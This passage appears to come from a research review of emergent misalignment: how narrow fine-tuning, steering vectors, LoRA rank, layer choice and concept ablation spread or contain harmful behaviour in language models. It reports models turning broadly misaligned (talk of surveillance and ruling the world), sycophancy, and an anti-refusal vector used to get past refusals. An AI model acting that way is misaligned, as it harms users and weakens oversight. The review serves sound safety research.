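The output always moves along the single direction $B$, and $A$ determines how far it moves for each token. Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that one such addition is enough to make a model broadly misaligned (recounted in Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*).

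In Qwen2.5-14B trained on bad medical advice, nine rank-1 additions, each at a different layer, led to misaligned answers on 11.25% of open-ended questions. Ordinary LoRA, with rank-32 additions to all 336 weight matrices, led to 18.8%. The smaller version trained hundreds of times fewer parameters, but its misalignment rate was only 40% lower. Even that reduction could reflect weaker learning, which can't be ruled out without in-domain rates for the two models.

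Training a single layer doesn't prevent leakage either. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, LoRA training on insecure code at just one of the 64 layers produced clear misalignment at layers 21 and 41, a moderate amount at layer 31 and almost none at layer 51. The evidence is plots of judged scores, not rates, and all of these models were less coherent than the original. Rank 32 generally produced more misalignment than rank 4, which matters for the dispute over rank below.

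### Steering vectors trained on one example

Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, reduced the training data as well as the intervention. Dunefsky gave Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct a request for a Python web server and the start of a response containing harmless code. Dunefsky then used gradient descent to train four steering vectors, each to make a different harmful continuation more likely, such as a command that deletes every file on the server. The vectors often made the model refuse to answer, so Dunefsky combined them with another vector trained to prevent refusals.

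The steered model then answered the eight standard questions, none of which is about code. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it used words beginning with "surveil" in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, depending on the vector. Neither the original model nor the model with only the anti-refusal vector ever did. Other counts are weaker evidence. For example, "emotional" appeared in up to 25 of 100 answers about gender roles, but the anti-refusal vector alone produced it in 18. These are word counts, so they can't be compared with the misalignment rates from fine-tuning.

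The vectors also taught the model very little of what they were trained for. Dunefsky puts the steered model's chance of writing the exact target snippet, the one training example, at less than one in a million, yet its answers to unrelated questions changed visibly. The chance is so low partly because any long piece of text is improbable, and the model may have written other harmful code more often.

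The type of leakage depended on the vector's strength. At low strength, most answers were fine. As the strength rose, more answers contained general talk of control and suppressing dissent, and at high strength the model answered the question about ruling the world with code and remarks about hacking. So the vector carried information about its training task into an unrelated question. Dunefsky did not notice broader misalignment when the target code was less obviously malicious, like the code in Betley and colleagues' dataset.

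### Steering vectors taken from a fine-tuned model

Cao and colleagues got their vectors from a different source. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code with LoRA, ran both it and the original on the 6,000 coding prompts, and averaged the difference between their hidden representations:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t \in T_i}\left(h^{f}_{l,t}(x_i) - h^{0}_{l,t}(x_i)\right)$$

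Here $h^f$ comes from the fine-tuned model and $h^0$ from the original, and $T_i$ is the set of tokens in prompt $x_i$. They then added a multiple of $v_l$ to the original model at a few layers while it answered harmful requests from two test sets, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a coherent, harmful answer.

| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
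|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

Steering caused more harmful compliance than fine-tuning in all twelve comparisons. In Llama3.1-8B, the fine-tuned model complied with fewer StrongREJECT requests than the original did, yet the vector taken from it raised compliance to 20.5%. The likely reason is that Cao and colleagues could multiply the vector well beyond the size of the shift that fine-tuning had caused. In Qwen3.5-27B, compliance rose sharply with the vector's strength before falling to nearly zero.

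These results therefore don't show that steering leaks more than fine-tuning at equal in-domain effect. The vector also comes from a model whose weights had already changed at many layers, so the experiment shows how much harm a few directions can cause, not what happens when the training itself is confined. And it measures compliance with harmful requests, which is not quite the same as emergent misalignment. A model that has only stopped refusing would score badly here, whereas emergently misaligned models can give harmful answers to innocent questions and still refuse many harmful requests.

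By another measure, steering leaked less than fine-tuning. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how much unrequested code it contained. On StrongREJECT, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B averaged 69.4 and the steered one averaged 10.3.

A smaller experiment, in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), does use the standard questions. Drake and Eberstadt calculated a misalignment direction in one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B by subtracting its average representation of aligned answers from that of misaligned ones. They then added this direction to another version of the model that shared only its pre-training with the first. Over three repetitions, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions of the same length as a control. A single direction can therefore cause some broad misalignment,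 though it caused little in this setting.

### The conflict over LoRA rank

Training fewer parameters did not reduce leakage in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on Qwen2.5-32B. They trained the instruction-tuned model on the 6,000 insecure-code examples, using either rank-32 LoRA or full fine-tuning. On the eight standard questions, 3.41% of the LoRA model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.34% of the fully fine-tuned model's. The contrast held across four random seeds. They also varied the LoRA rank, with one run per rank, and found that misalignment fell as rank rose.

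| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

Gulati and Raval (2026) report the opposite in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They trained Gemma3-4B, which accepts images as well as text, to give racist answers about photographs of faces. Misalignment on questions about unrelated photographs rose with every increase in rank.

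| | Drake and Eberstadt | Gulati and Raval |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6,000 insecure-code examples | 1,500 racist answers about faces |
| LoRA learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| Test | Eight open-ended questions | 250 questions about everyday photographs |
| Measure | Share of answers judged misaligned | Worst of three scores per question (0–100), averaged |
| Lowest rank | 10.4% at rank 1 | 39.1 at rank 8 |
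| Highest rank | 1.3% at rank 64 | 71.4 at rank 256 |

The score of 39.1 may be unreliable, because Gulati and Raval report the same figure and margin of error for a different model trained on only 10% harmful data. But the trend doesn't depend on that score, since the average on text-only questions rose from 1.2 at rank 8 to 41.2 at rank 128.

The simplest explanation for Gulati and Raval's result is that the higher-rank models learned more. They trained each model for one pass over the same data and did not match the models on how racist their answers about faces had become, so the rank-8 model may just be less well trained.

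This can't explain Drake and Eberstadt's result. Their higher-rank models seem to have learned more of the task while leaking less misalignment, so comparing models that had learned the task equally well would widen the gap. But their measure of task learning is unreliable. The insecure-code rates in the table go up and down, and under full fine-tuning the model trained on insecure code wrote it 10.8% of the time, barely more than the 9.7% for a control trained on secure code. It is therefore unclear how well the fully fine-tuned model had learned the narrow behaviour that supposedly didn't spread.

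How the LoRA addition is scaled might matter too. Gulati and Raval set $\alpha = r$, so the multiplier $\alpha/r$ was 1 at every rank. Drake and Eberstadt used a variant whose multiplier is $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$. If they kept $\alpha$ at 64, the value they used for their main rank-32 runs, the multiplier fell from 64 at rank 1 to 8 at rank 64. Each training step would then have changed the low-rank models more, which would be consistent with their lower coherence, and the table would partly show the effect of training strength.

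The two tests also differ in how far they are from the training data. Many everyday photographs show people, and Gulati and Raval's examples include racial stereotypes in answers to ordinary questions about images. Some of what they count as broad misalignment is the trained behaviour applied to new pictures, and a model that learns the behaviour better will apply it to more of them.

Images do not fully explain the difference, because rank 32 leaked more than rank 4 in the single-layer experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which also used insecure code. Model size probably matters too, because when Drake and Eberstadt repeated their rank comparison on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. The falling pattern therefore comes from one set of runs on one model, and I would not expect it in a 4-billion-parameter model like Gulati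 and Raval's.

Even in Qwen2.5-32B, the trained behaviour still spread to other tasks in the higher-capacity models. As capacity rose, the share of answers written in prose fell from about 80% to 12%, and the rest were largely code, although none of the questions asks for code. The switch to code doesn't explain away the drop in misalignment, because the misalignment rate also fell among coherent prose answers. But answering a question about dinner guests with a program is also leakage, so higher capacity reduced the leakage of misalignment while greatly increasing the leakage of code.

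### Is there room to learn when to misbehave?

A model that misbehaves only on the training task has to learn a condition as well as a behaviour, such as giving bad advice on medical questions but normal answers everywhere else. A tightly limited intervention may be unable to represent the condition, as one of Betley's co-authors suggested in a comment on Dunefsky's post. Ordinary fine-tuning can memorise its examples, and the co-authors had found that it needs varied data to cause broad misalignment. A steering vector can't memorise, so training it on even one example pushes it towards a general solution from the start. Dunefsky largely agreed, but added that the training loss might also be responsible, because it was set to target a fixed, modest probability of the harmful snippet rather than maximise it.

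Drake and Eberstadt explain their rank results in a similar way. They argue that a low-rank addition is too limited to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so training uses a misaligned persona that the model already has. To test this, they moved the original model's representations slightly along the persona direction and measured the change in training loss. The loss on insecure code fell with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning, the slope was almost zero (−0.004), as though the persona was no longer useful. The control weakens this evidence, because the slope was also −0.37 on secure code, and LoRA training on secure code did not make the model broadly misaligned. Most of the benefit therefore has nothing to do with insecurity.

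A steering vector makes the same edit on every input. In a rank-1 LoRA, the edit can depend on the input in a simple way, because the product $A \cdot z$ can be large on medical text and close to zero elsewhere. If limited capacity for such conditions were the main cause of leakage, rank-1 LoRA should leak less than a steering vector, and methods with plenty of capacity should hardly leak at all.

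The second prediction clearly fails. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice. The rate was 13.9% after full fine-tuning on risky financial advice and 6.4% on dangerous sports advice. Drake and Eberstadt also cite work in which full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o, so their finding that the behaviour stayed contained doesn't extend to every model.

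Drake and Eberstadt accept that capacity is only part of the explanation. They propose that insecure code is far from general misalignment in the model's representations, so a model with enough capacity can learn it separately. Bad medical advice, they suggest, is so close that learning it leads to broad misalignment under any method. This could reconcile the rank results, since racist answers are openly harmful and would count as close. The explanation is still loose, because their direct measure of distance barely separates medical advice from code.

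The nine rank-1 additions trained on medical advice are perhaps the best test of whether a small intervention can limit a trained behaviour to a particular context. Two of the nine appeared to specialise in medical misalignment, and six in misalignment on other subjects. The additions had the capacity to learn something specific to medicine, and partly did so, but the model still became broadly misaligned.

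Limited capacity can force an intervention to generalise to other tasks, most clearly with steering vectors. But extra capacity doesn't ensure that the intervention learns to confine the behaviour to the training task, because a loss on that task alone doesn't reward doing so.

### Side effects close to the target

Tests on unrelated questions can miss leakage into behaviours close to the one a developer meant to change. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) calls the absence of unintended changes "specificity" and divides it into three kinds. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means the model keeps related behaviours that should not change. Robustness specificity means those behaviours also hold up on unusual inputs.

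The tests used steering to reduce overrefusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous, and to reduce answers that are unfaithful to the information supplied. For overrefusal, the related behaviour is refusing harmful requests, and the unusual inputs are jailbreaks.

Steering largely passed the tests of general and control specificity in both cases, but it consistently failed the tests of robustness. All the methods for reducing overrefusal worked without harming general abilities or the refusal of plainly worded harmful requests, but they made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. A developer who tested only general abilities and plainly worded harmful requests would have concluded that the intervention was precise.

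## Choosing which layers and components may change

The number of parameters a developer trains is a poor predictor of how far a behaviour will spread. The location of those parameters in the model may matter more. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* by training five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes in full and sometimes in only three consecutive layers.

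Each model was trained to show either unsafe behaviour or sycophancy. The training data for unsafe behaviour gave dangerous answers to questions about either medicine or extreme sports. The test questions covered whichever of these subjects was not used in training, plus cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social advice. For sycophancy, the models were trained to agree with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine, then tested on other subjects. A second language model judged whether each answer showed the trained behaviour.

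Most leakage studies compare one or two finished models. Mukherjee and colleagues trained many versions of each model, with learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², which produced in-domain rates from almost nothing to almost 100%. They could then plot the off-target rate against the in-domain rate and compare whole curves.

### The probit-linear relation

The curves become roughly straight lines after a probit transform. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$ goes the other way, from a share to a value of $z$. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into about 2, so a rise from 84% to 98% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 84%. With $p_{\text{in}}$ for the in-domain rate and $p_{\text{out}}$ for the off-target rate, the relation is

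$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it, and $\alpha$ is the intercept. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would become infinite, so Mukherjee and colleagues add 0.5 to the number of positive answers and 1 to the total.

A simple model shows how such a line could arise, though it is only an illustration and not their explanation. Suppose a single number $m$ describes how unsafe a model has become, and each prompt gets an unsafe answer once $m$ passes that prompt's threshold. If the thresholds in each domain follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the unsafe rate is $\Phi((m-\mu)/\sigma)$. Eliminating $m$ between the two domains gives

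$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{in}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Training that only raises $m$ moves the model along this line. Getting off the line would require training to affect the two domains differently.

When Mukherjee and colleagues trained all layers, one line per pair of domains fitted the runs of all five models well. In the 14 pairs they highlight, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation ($R^2 \ge 0.9$). Predicting a new model was harder: when they fitted each line on four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe behaviour and 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical error was about 10 percentage points. In 7 of the 50 tests of unsafe behaviour, the line predicted worse than the fifth model's own average.

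### Settings that only move a model along the line

A lower learning rate or shorter training reduced leakage mainly by making the model learn less. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, worked the same way. In Qwen2.5-14B trained on medical advice, the slope for any one test domain varied by at most 0.13 across weight-decay settings. Full-parameter training and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256 also gave slopes within 0.13 of each other.

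If LoRA rank hardly changes the slope, Gulati and Raval's higher-rank models probably leaked more only because they had learned more. Drake and Eberstadt's opposite result remains unexplained, but they trained on insecure code, which Mukherjee and colleagues did not test.

### Early and late layers

The slope depended on which layers could learn. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on the medical domain and tested them on DIY, the slope was 0.63 if only the first three layers were trainable and 0.37 if only the last three were. Training the late layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe behaviour, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. Slopes tended to fall steadily as the three trainable layers moved deeper. The pattern held in Falcon Mamba, which has no attention layers, so it doesn't seem to depend on attention.

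The off-target rate depends on the intercept as well as the slope. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts in both domains, and that both lines pass through that point because both kinds of training start from the same model. The intercepts are then −0.76 for early layers and −1.29 for late layers. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the late-layer line had the early-layer intercept instead.

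| In-domain rate | Off-target: early layers | Off-target: late layers, same starting model | Off-target: late layers, same intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 11% |
| 50% | 22% | 10% | 22% |
| 90% | 52% | 21% | 39% |

A shallower slope helps a lot at high in-domain rates under either assumption. But with equal intercepts, the lines cross at an in-domain rate of 50%, and below that rate the late layers would leak more. The slopes therefore need to be checked against actual runs.

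### Comparing runs that learned equally well

Mukherjee and colleagues paired early-layer and late-layer runs of the same model whose in-domain rates were within two percentage points of each other. The runs in a pair had the same settings except for the learning rate. They tested most of the 302 pairs on several subjects, which gave 1,450 comparisons.

Across all comparisons, late-layer training had the lower off-target rate 63.2% of the time, with a median difference of only 1.95 points. But many of these runs had barely learned the behaviour, so little of it could spread to other tasks. In the 376 comparisons where both runs had in-domain rates of at least 50%, late-layer training had the lower off-target rate 94.4% of the time, with a median difference of 28.2 points. These results look more like the shared-starting-point column in the table than the equal-intercept one.

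This is probably the best-matched evidence that the choice of site affects leakage. About three quarters of the pairs came from Qwen2.5-14B, and one pair of runs often supplied several comparisons, so the totals overstate the number of independent results. The pairs also compare early layers with late ones, whereas a developer would more likely choose between late layers and ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-14B, late-layer slopes were below full-model slopes in all ten pairs of domains, by a median of 0.28, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not match those runs on in-domain rate.

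The off-target subjects are also fairly close to the training data. Dangerous advice about a ladder is fairly similar to dangerous advice about medication, and both are quite unlike wanting to rule the world. Mukherjee and colleagues compared their judge with Betley and colleagues' stricter scoring on 547,156 answers. Their judge rated 25.4% of the answers as unsafe, while the stricter scoring rated 4.3% as misaligned. Most of the leakage in this study is therefore careless or risky advice. Early layers still had steeper slopes under the stricter scoring.

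Training later layers also seems to limit useful generalisation. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on passages from other sources and in other languages. The slope was again shallower for later layers. If narrow data contains both a useful skill and a harmful trait, training later layers may therefore reduce how far both of them generalise.

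### Where the depth pattern fails

Sycophancy spread almost equally from early and late layers. The lines for both were close to $p_{\text{out}} = p_{\text{in}}$, so a model that had learned to flatter users about law flattered them roughly as often about finance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises so easily that the other subjects behave as if they were in-domain. The form of the prompts may contribute. In their law and medicine examples, a user gives a name and then states a false belief, and a model could learn to agree with anything in that form.

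Training only the early layers can be worse than training the whole model, even though it changes far fewer parameters. In OLMo-3-7B, with medical training and extreme-sports testing, the slope was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for all layers and 0.69 for the last three. But in Qwen2.5-7B, with medical training and cybersecurity testing, the early-layer and full-model slopes were both about 0.77.

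The depth pattern did not appear with steering. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated steering vectors from a Qwen2.5-14B model trained on bad medical advice and added them to the original model, one layer at a time. Vectors at middle layers caused unsafe answers most often, while those at early and late layers often caused few. The slopes were noisy and showed no consistent trend with depth. So a result about which layers to train may not carry over to steering vectors or ReFT edits, even though all three methods act at chosen layers.

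It is unclear why training late layers spreads behaviour less to other domains. If the overlap account is right, either prompts from different domains have less similar representations in late layers, or the model uses those layers' outputs in less similar ways. Mukherjee and colleagues measured neither and leave the cause open. The steering results are evidence against the idea that behaviour spreads most from training the layers where the model's representation of unsafe behaviour is most accessible.

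### Does finding a behaviour show where to train?

One intuitive approach is to find the part of a model that produces a behaviour and train only that part. Researchers have tested this most carefully on facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined causal tracing, which earlier researchers had used to decide where to edit a fact.

Causal tracing begins with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", to which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher adds random noise to the representations of the words "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. She then restores the original representations at a few neighbouring layers and leaves the rest of the run noisy. If the probability recovers, those layers carried information about the fact. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes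 back:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.5, their tracing effect would be 0.54.

Hase and colleagues found that the size of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well edits there worked. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-1 change to the MLP in one layer. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

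A ceiling effect may explain part of this result. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, which left little failure for tracing to predict. The 94.7% may mostly reflect poor results at the last layer. But the ceiling also supports the main conclusion, because ROME could overwrite a fact at almost any layer, wherever the model stored it. Hase and colleagues report the same lack of connection with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. On that task, tracing had some predictive value, but choosing an early-to-middle layer regardless of the tracing result still worked better.

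Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that a different kind of localisation works. They divide the recall of a fact into two stages. First, some MLP layers look up information about a subject and add it to the residual stream. Later components then extract the relevant part and turn it into an answer. Methods that score components by their effect on the output tend to select components from the second stage. Editing these can change the answer to one kind of question but leave the fact in the hidden representations, so the model can still use it to answer another kind.

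To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden representations at each layer. They chose to train the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give false answers, for example about the sports of 16 or 64 athletes. The loss also included terms to keep the models' behaviour on other facts and general text unchanged. For a fair comparison, they trained the same number of parameters in the lookup layers, in the components found by output tracing and in randomly chosen components.

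Training the lookup layers gave the most robust edits. The old facts were harder to recover, whether Guo and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. They also report fewer side effects. Training the components found by output tracing was often no better than training the whole model.

These two studies are compatible, since ROME's success score measures whether an edit changes the answer to a particular prompt, while Guo and colleagues also test whether the old answer persists elsewhere. A fact may be easy to override at almost any layer but hard to remove except where the model retrieves it. Localisation can therefore help with leakage if it identifies what a component does as well as how much it affects the output. This requires a fairly detailed account of the computation, which is harder to get for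 a behaviour such as giving bad advice than for a fact such as which sport an athlete plays.

LoFiT does not need such an account, because it selects which attention heads to edit during training. Yin and colleagues compared heads selected for the right task with heads selected for a different one, and they conclude that LoFiT finds task-specific heads. This is evidence that where a model is edited affects how well it learns. It does not show that a behaviour learned through well-chosen heads stays within its task, because other tasks may use the same heads.

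### Freezing the components that two tasks share

In the three-weight example, the leak disappeared when training could change only the weight that the other task did not use. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tried something similar in small language models with three kinds of task: classifying reviews as positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French.

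Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching to identify the parts of the model that were important for each task. An edge is a connection that carries information from one component, such as an attention head or an MLP, to a later one. The method runs the model on an ordinary input and on a corrupted copy with the crucial words masked. It estimates an edge's importance by multiplying the change in its signal between the two runs by the gradient of the task score with respect to that signal. The researchers kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each task and measured how much the sets overlapped.

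Fine-tuning on one task usually made the model worse at tasks of a different kind, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more components. Freezing the shared components and fine-tuning the rest of the model on the first task led to a higher score on the second task than ordinary fine-tuning did. This held in all nine cases, across two models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and the improvement ranged from 2% to 84%.

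These improvements are relative, so they can be large even when a model still scores far below its original level. For instance, fine-tuning the smaller model on film reviews cut its score on one translation dataset by 88%. A 78% improvement from freezing would raise that score from 12% to only about 21% of the original.

Li and colleagues also do not report how well the models learned the first task with the shared components frozen, so some of the improvement could come from the models learning less of that task. Nor did they test freezing an equal number of randomly chosen components. Freezing any large part of a model might protect other tasks somewhat, so without this control we can't tell how much the choice of components mattered.

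Overlap alone does not determine whether training on one task helps or harms another. In Llama-3.2-1B, two question-answering datasets shared 31% of their top edges, and training on one roughly tripled the score on the other. Film reviews and question answering shared 32%, but training on the reviews cut the question-answering score by 90%. Freezing shared components might therefore also prevent a model from improving at related tasks.

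### Attention heads shared by misaligned models

If different harmful datasets cause misalignment through the same few components, a developer might be able to protect those components whatever the training data contains. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for such components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B that they had trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice.

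For each version, they calculated a misalignment direction the same way Drake and Eberstadt did. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the representation at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads they ranked in each model, three were in the top five for all three versions.

Next, they let the fine-tuned models write answers while replacing the output of the top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

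| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The effect is large for the financial and sports models and doesn't come from incoherent answers. But it was measured on nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Haseeb and Tahir also don't report how often the altered models still gave bad advice in their training domains, so the replacement may have weakened the trained behaviour everywhere, not only outside those domains.

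They made these replacements after training. Freezing the same heads during training could give a different result, because the model might learn the behaviour through the many other heads and MLPs that LoRA can change. The shared heads may also be specific to this kind of data, since all three datasets consist of ordinary-looking advice and misalignment directions converge mainly among datasets with similar formats.

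Finding the same heads in several models does not prove that they do the same thing in each. Haseeb and Tahir cite work by Li and Subramani in which circuits for very different tasks overlapped substantially. The pair tested for a shared function by moving the outputs of the three common heads from one misaligned model to another. On average, the transplanted outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own heads on its preference for misaligned answers. This suggests that the heads have similar roles, at least in models that share pre-training.

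### Heads that help one task and harm another

In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) found that switching off a few attention heads can make a model better at a task without any training. They measured the effect of switching off each head alone, took the ten most promising, and tried every combination of up to three. They chose the heads using one set of examples and tested the result on another. Accuracy rose for all 12 pairs of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, whose arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%.

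They offer a possible explanation, based on a small attention model that learns two tasks at once. Both tasks receive an input $U$, which is either 1 or −1. Task A should ignore it, and task B should multiply it by $a$. The model has to use one coefficient $w$ for both, so the errors due to $U$ are

$$E_A = w^2, \qquad E_B = (w-a)^2$$

Training on both tasks equally leads to the compromise $w = a/2$, where each task's error is $a^2/4$. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, from a very small random starting point, gradient descent concentrates each input's coefficient in a single head. In their model with three heads, there is a 4/9 chance that the head carrying $U$ carries neither of the other two inputs that the tasks need. Switching off that head sets $w$ to zero, which removes task A's error but quadruples task B's to $a^2$.

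In this model, the head that seems only to interfere with task A is necessary for task B. Nguyen and colleagues tested each altered model only on the task for which they had chosen the heads, so it is unknown whether the same is true of the heads in real language models.

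## Removing unwanted directions during fine-tuning

An attention head or layer can serve many tasks, so freezing it may protect one task but hinder another. Developers can intervene more precisely on a direction in the hidden representations. If they know which direction carries an unwanted concept, they can remove that direction during training, so the model has to learn the task without using it.

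Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) call this concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. It is meant for cases where the developer can't fix the training data, such as when every example fits both the intended lesson and an unwanted one.

### How CAFT works

The developer first needs candidate directions, which can come from principal component analysis (PCA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). PCA finds the directions along which a large set of vectors varies most. Here the vectors come from comparing a fine-tuned model's hidden representations with the original model's. An SAE splits each hidden representation into a few active features out of many thousands, each with its own direction. Both methods need only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, so the developer doesn't have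 to collect examples of the misbehaviour.

Next, someone has to read the text on which each direction is most active and judge what the direction means. In the models trained on insecure code, some directions were active on text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. The developer picks the directions that look undesirable and unnecessary for the task.

She then fine-tunes the original model with those directions removed. At the chosen layers, every training pass replaces the hidden representation $h$ with

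$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h$$

The columns of $V$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and they span the unwanted subspace. For example, if $V$ has the single column $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, then $h \cdot v = 2$, so the projection subtracts $2v$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $v$.

The projection also changes the gradient. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h'$, the gradient with respect to $h$ is $g - VV^{\top}g$, which has no component inside the subspace. There is therefore no gradient signal to strengthen the concept at that layer, and the next layer can't learn to use the concept because the projection always removes it from the input.

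After training, the developer removes the projection and deploys the model. This makes the concept available again, which is useful because a model may need to represent violence, for example, to discuss the news. The developer hopes the weights have learned the task without linking it to the concept, but this is not guaranteed. Weight changes in earlier layers may also move the representations along $V$, and that movement does not affect the loss while the projection is in place.

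### What the models still learned

Casademunt and colleagues tested CAFT on three tasks. In the first, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B on insecure code. CAFT reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the models worse at the trained task. PCA worked better than SAE features on this task, reducing misaligned answers 18-fold for Qwen and sixfold for Mistral.

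They also ruled out that the CAFT models had just learned less. They scored how vulnerable each model's code was and compared the CAFT models with models trained in the ordinary way on fewer insecure examples. At the same vulnerability score, the CAFT models were much less misaligned, which makes the result considerably stronger than the tenfold figure alone. Removing directions chosen for their meaning also reduced misalignment more than removing random directions or the most prominent ones, so the benefit depends on which directions are removed.

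The other two tasks were multiple-choice problems with a misleading pattern in every training example. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun for a sentence, but it could get every training answer right by following stereotypes about gender and professions. In the other, each prompt contained two questions with two sets of answers, and the model had to learn which question to ignore. In the test examples, the misleading pattern pointed to the wrong answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models usually followed the wrong rule. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some settings. SAE features worked better than PCA on these tasks.

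CAFT failed when one question was about subject-verb agreement and the other about pronouns. The researchers struggled to find directions that separated these two similar concepts. The method also takes a lot of manual work, and automated descriptions of the directions were not as good as human ones.

The timing of the removal seems to matter. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) studied models that had learned to write vulnerable code from examples labelled "DO NOT USE". Setting four SAE features to zero while a model wrote its answers left the rate of vulnerable code at 88%, whereas keeping them at zero throughout fine-tuning cut it to 0%. This is thin evidence from models with at most 3 billion parameters. It also concerns the trained behaviour itself, so it shows that ablation during training can remove a behaviour, but not that it can stop one from spreading to other tasks.

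### Removing a persona subspace

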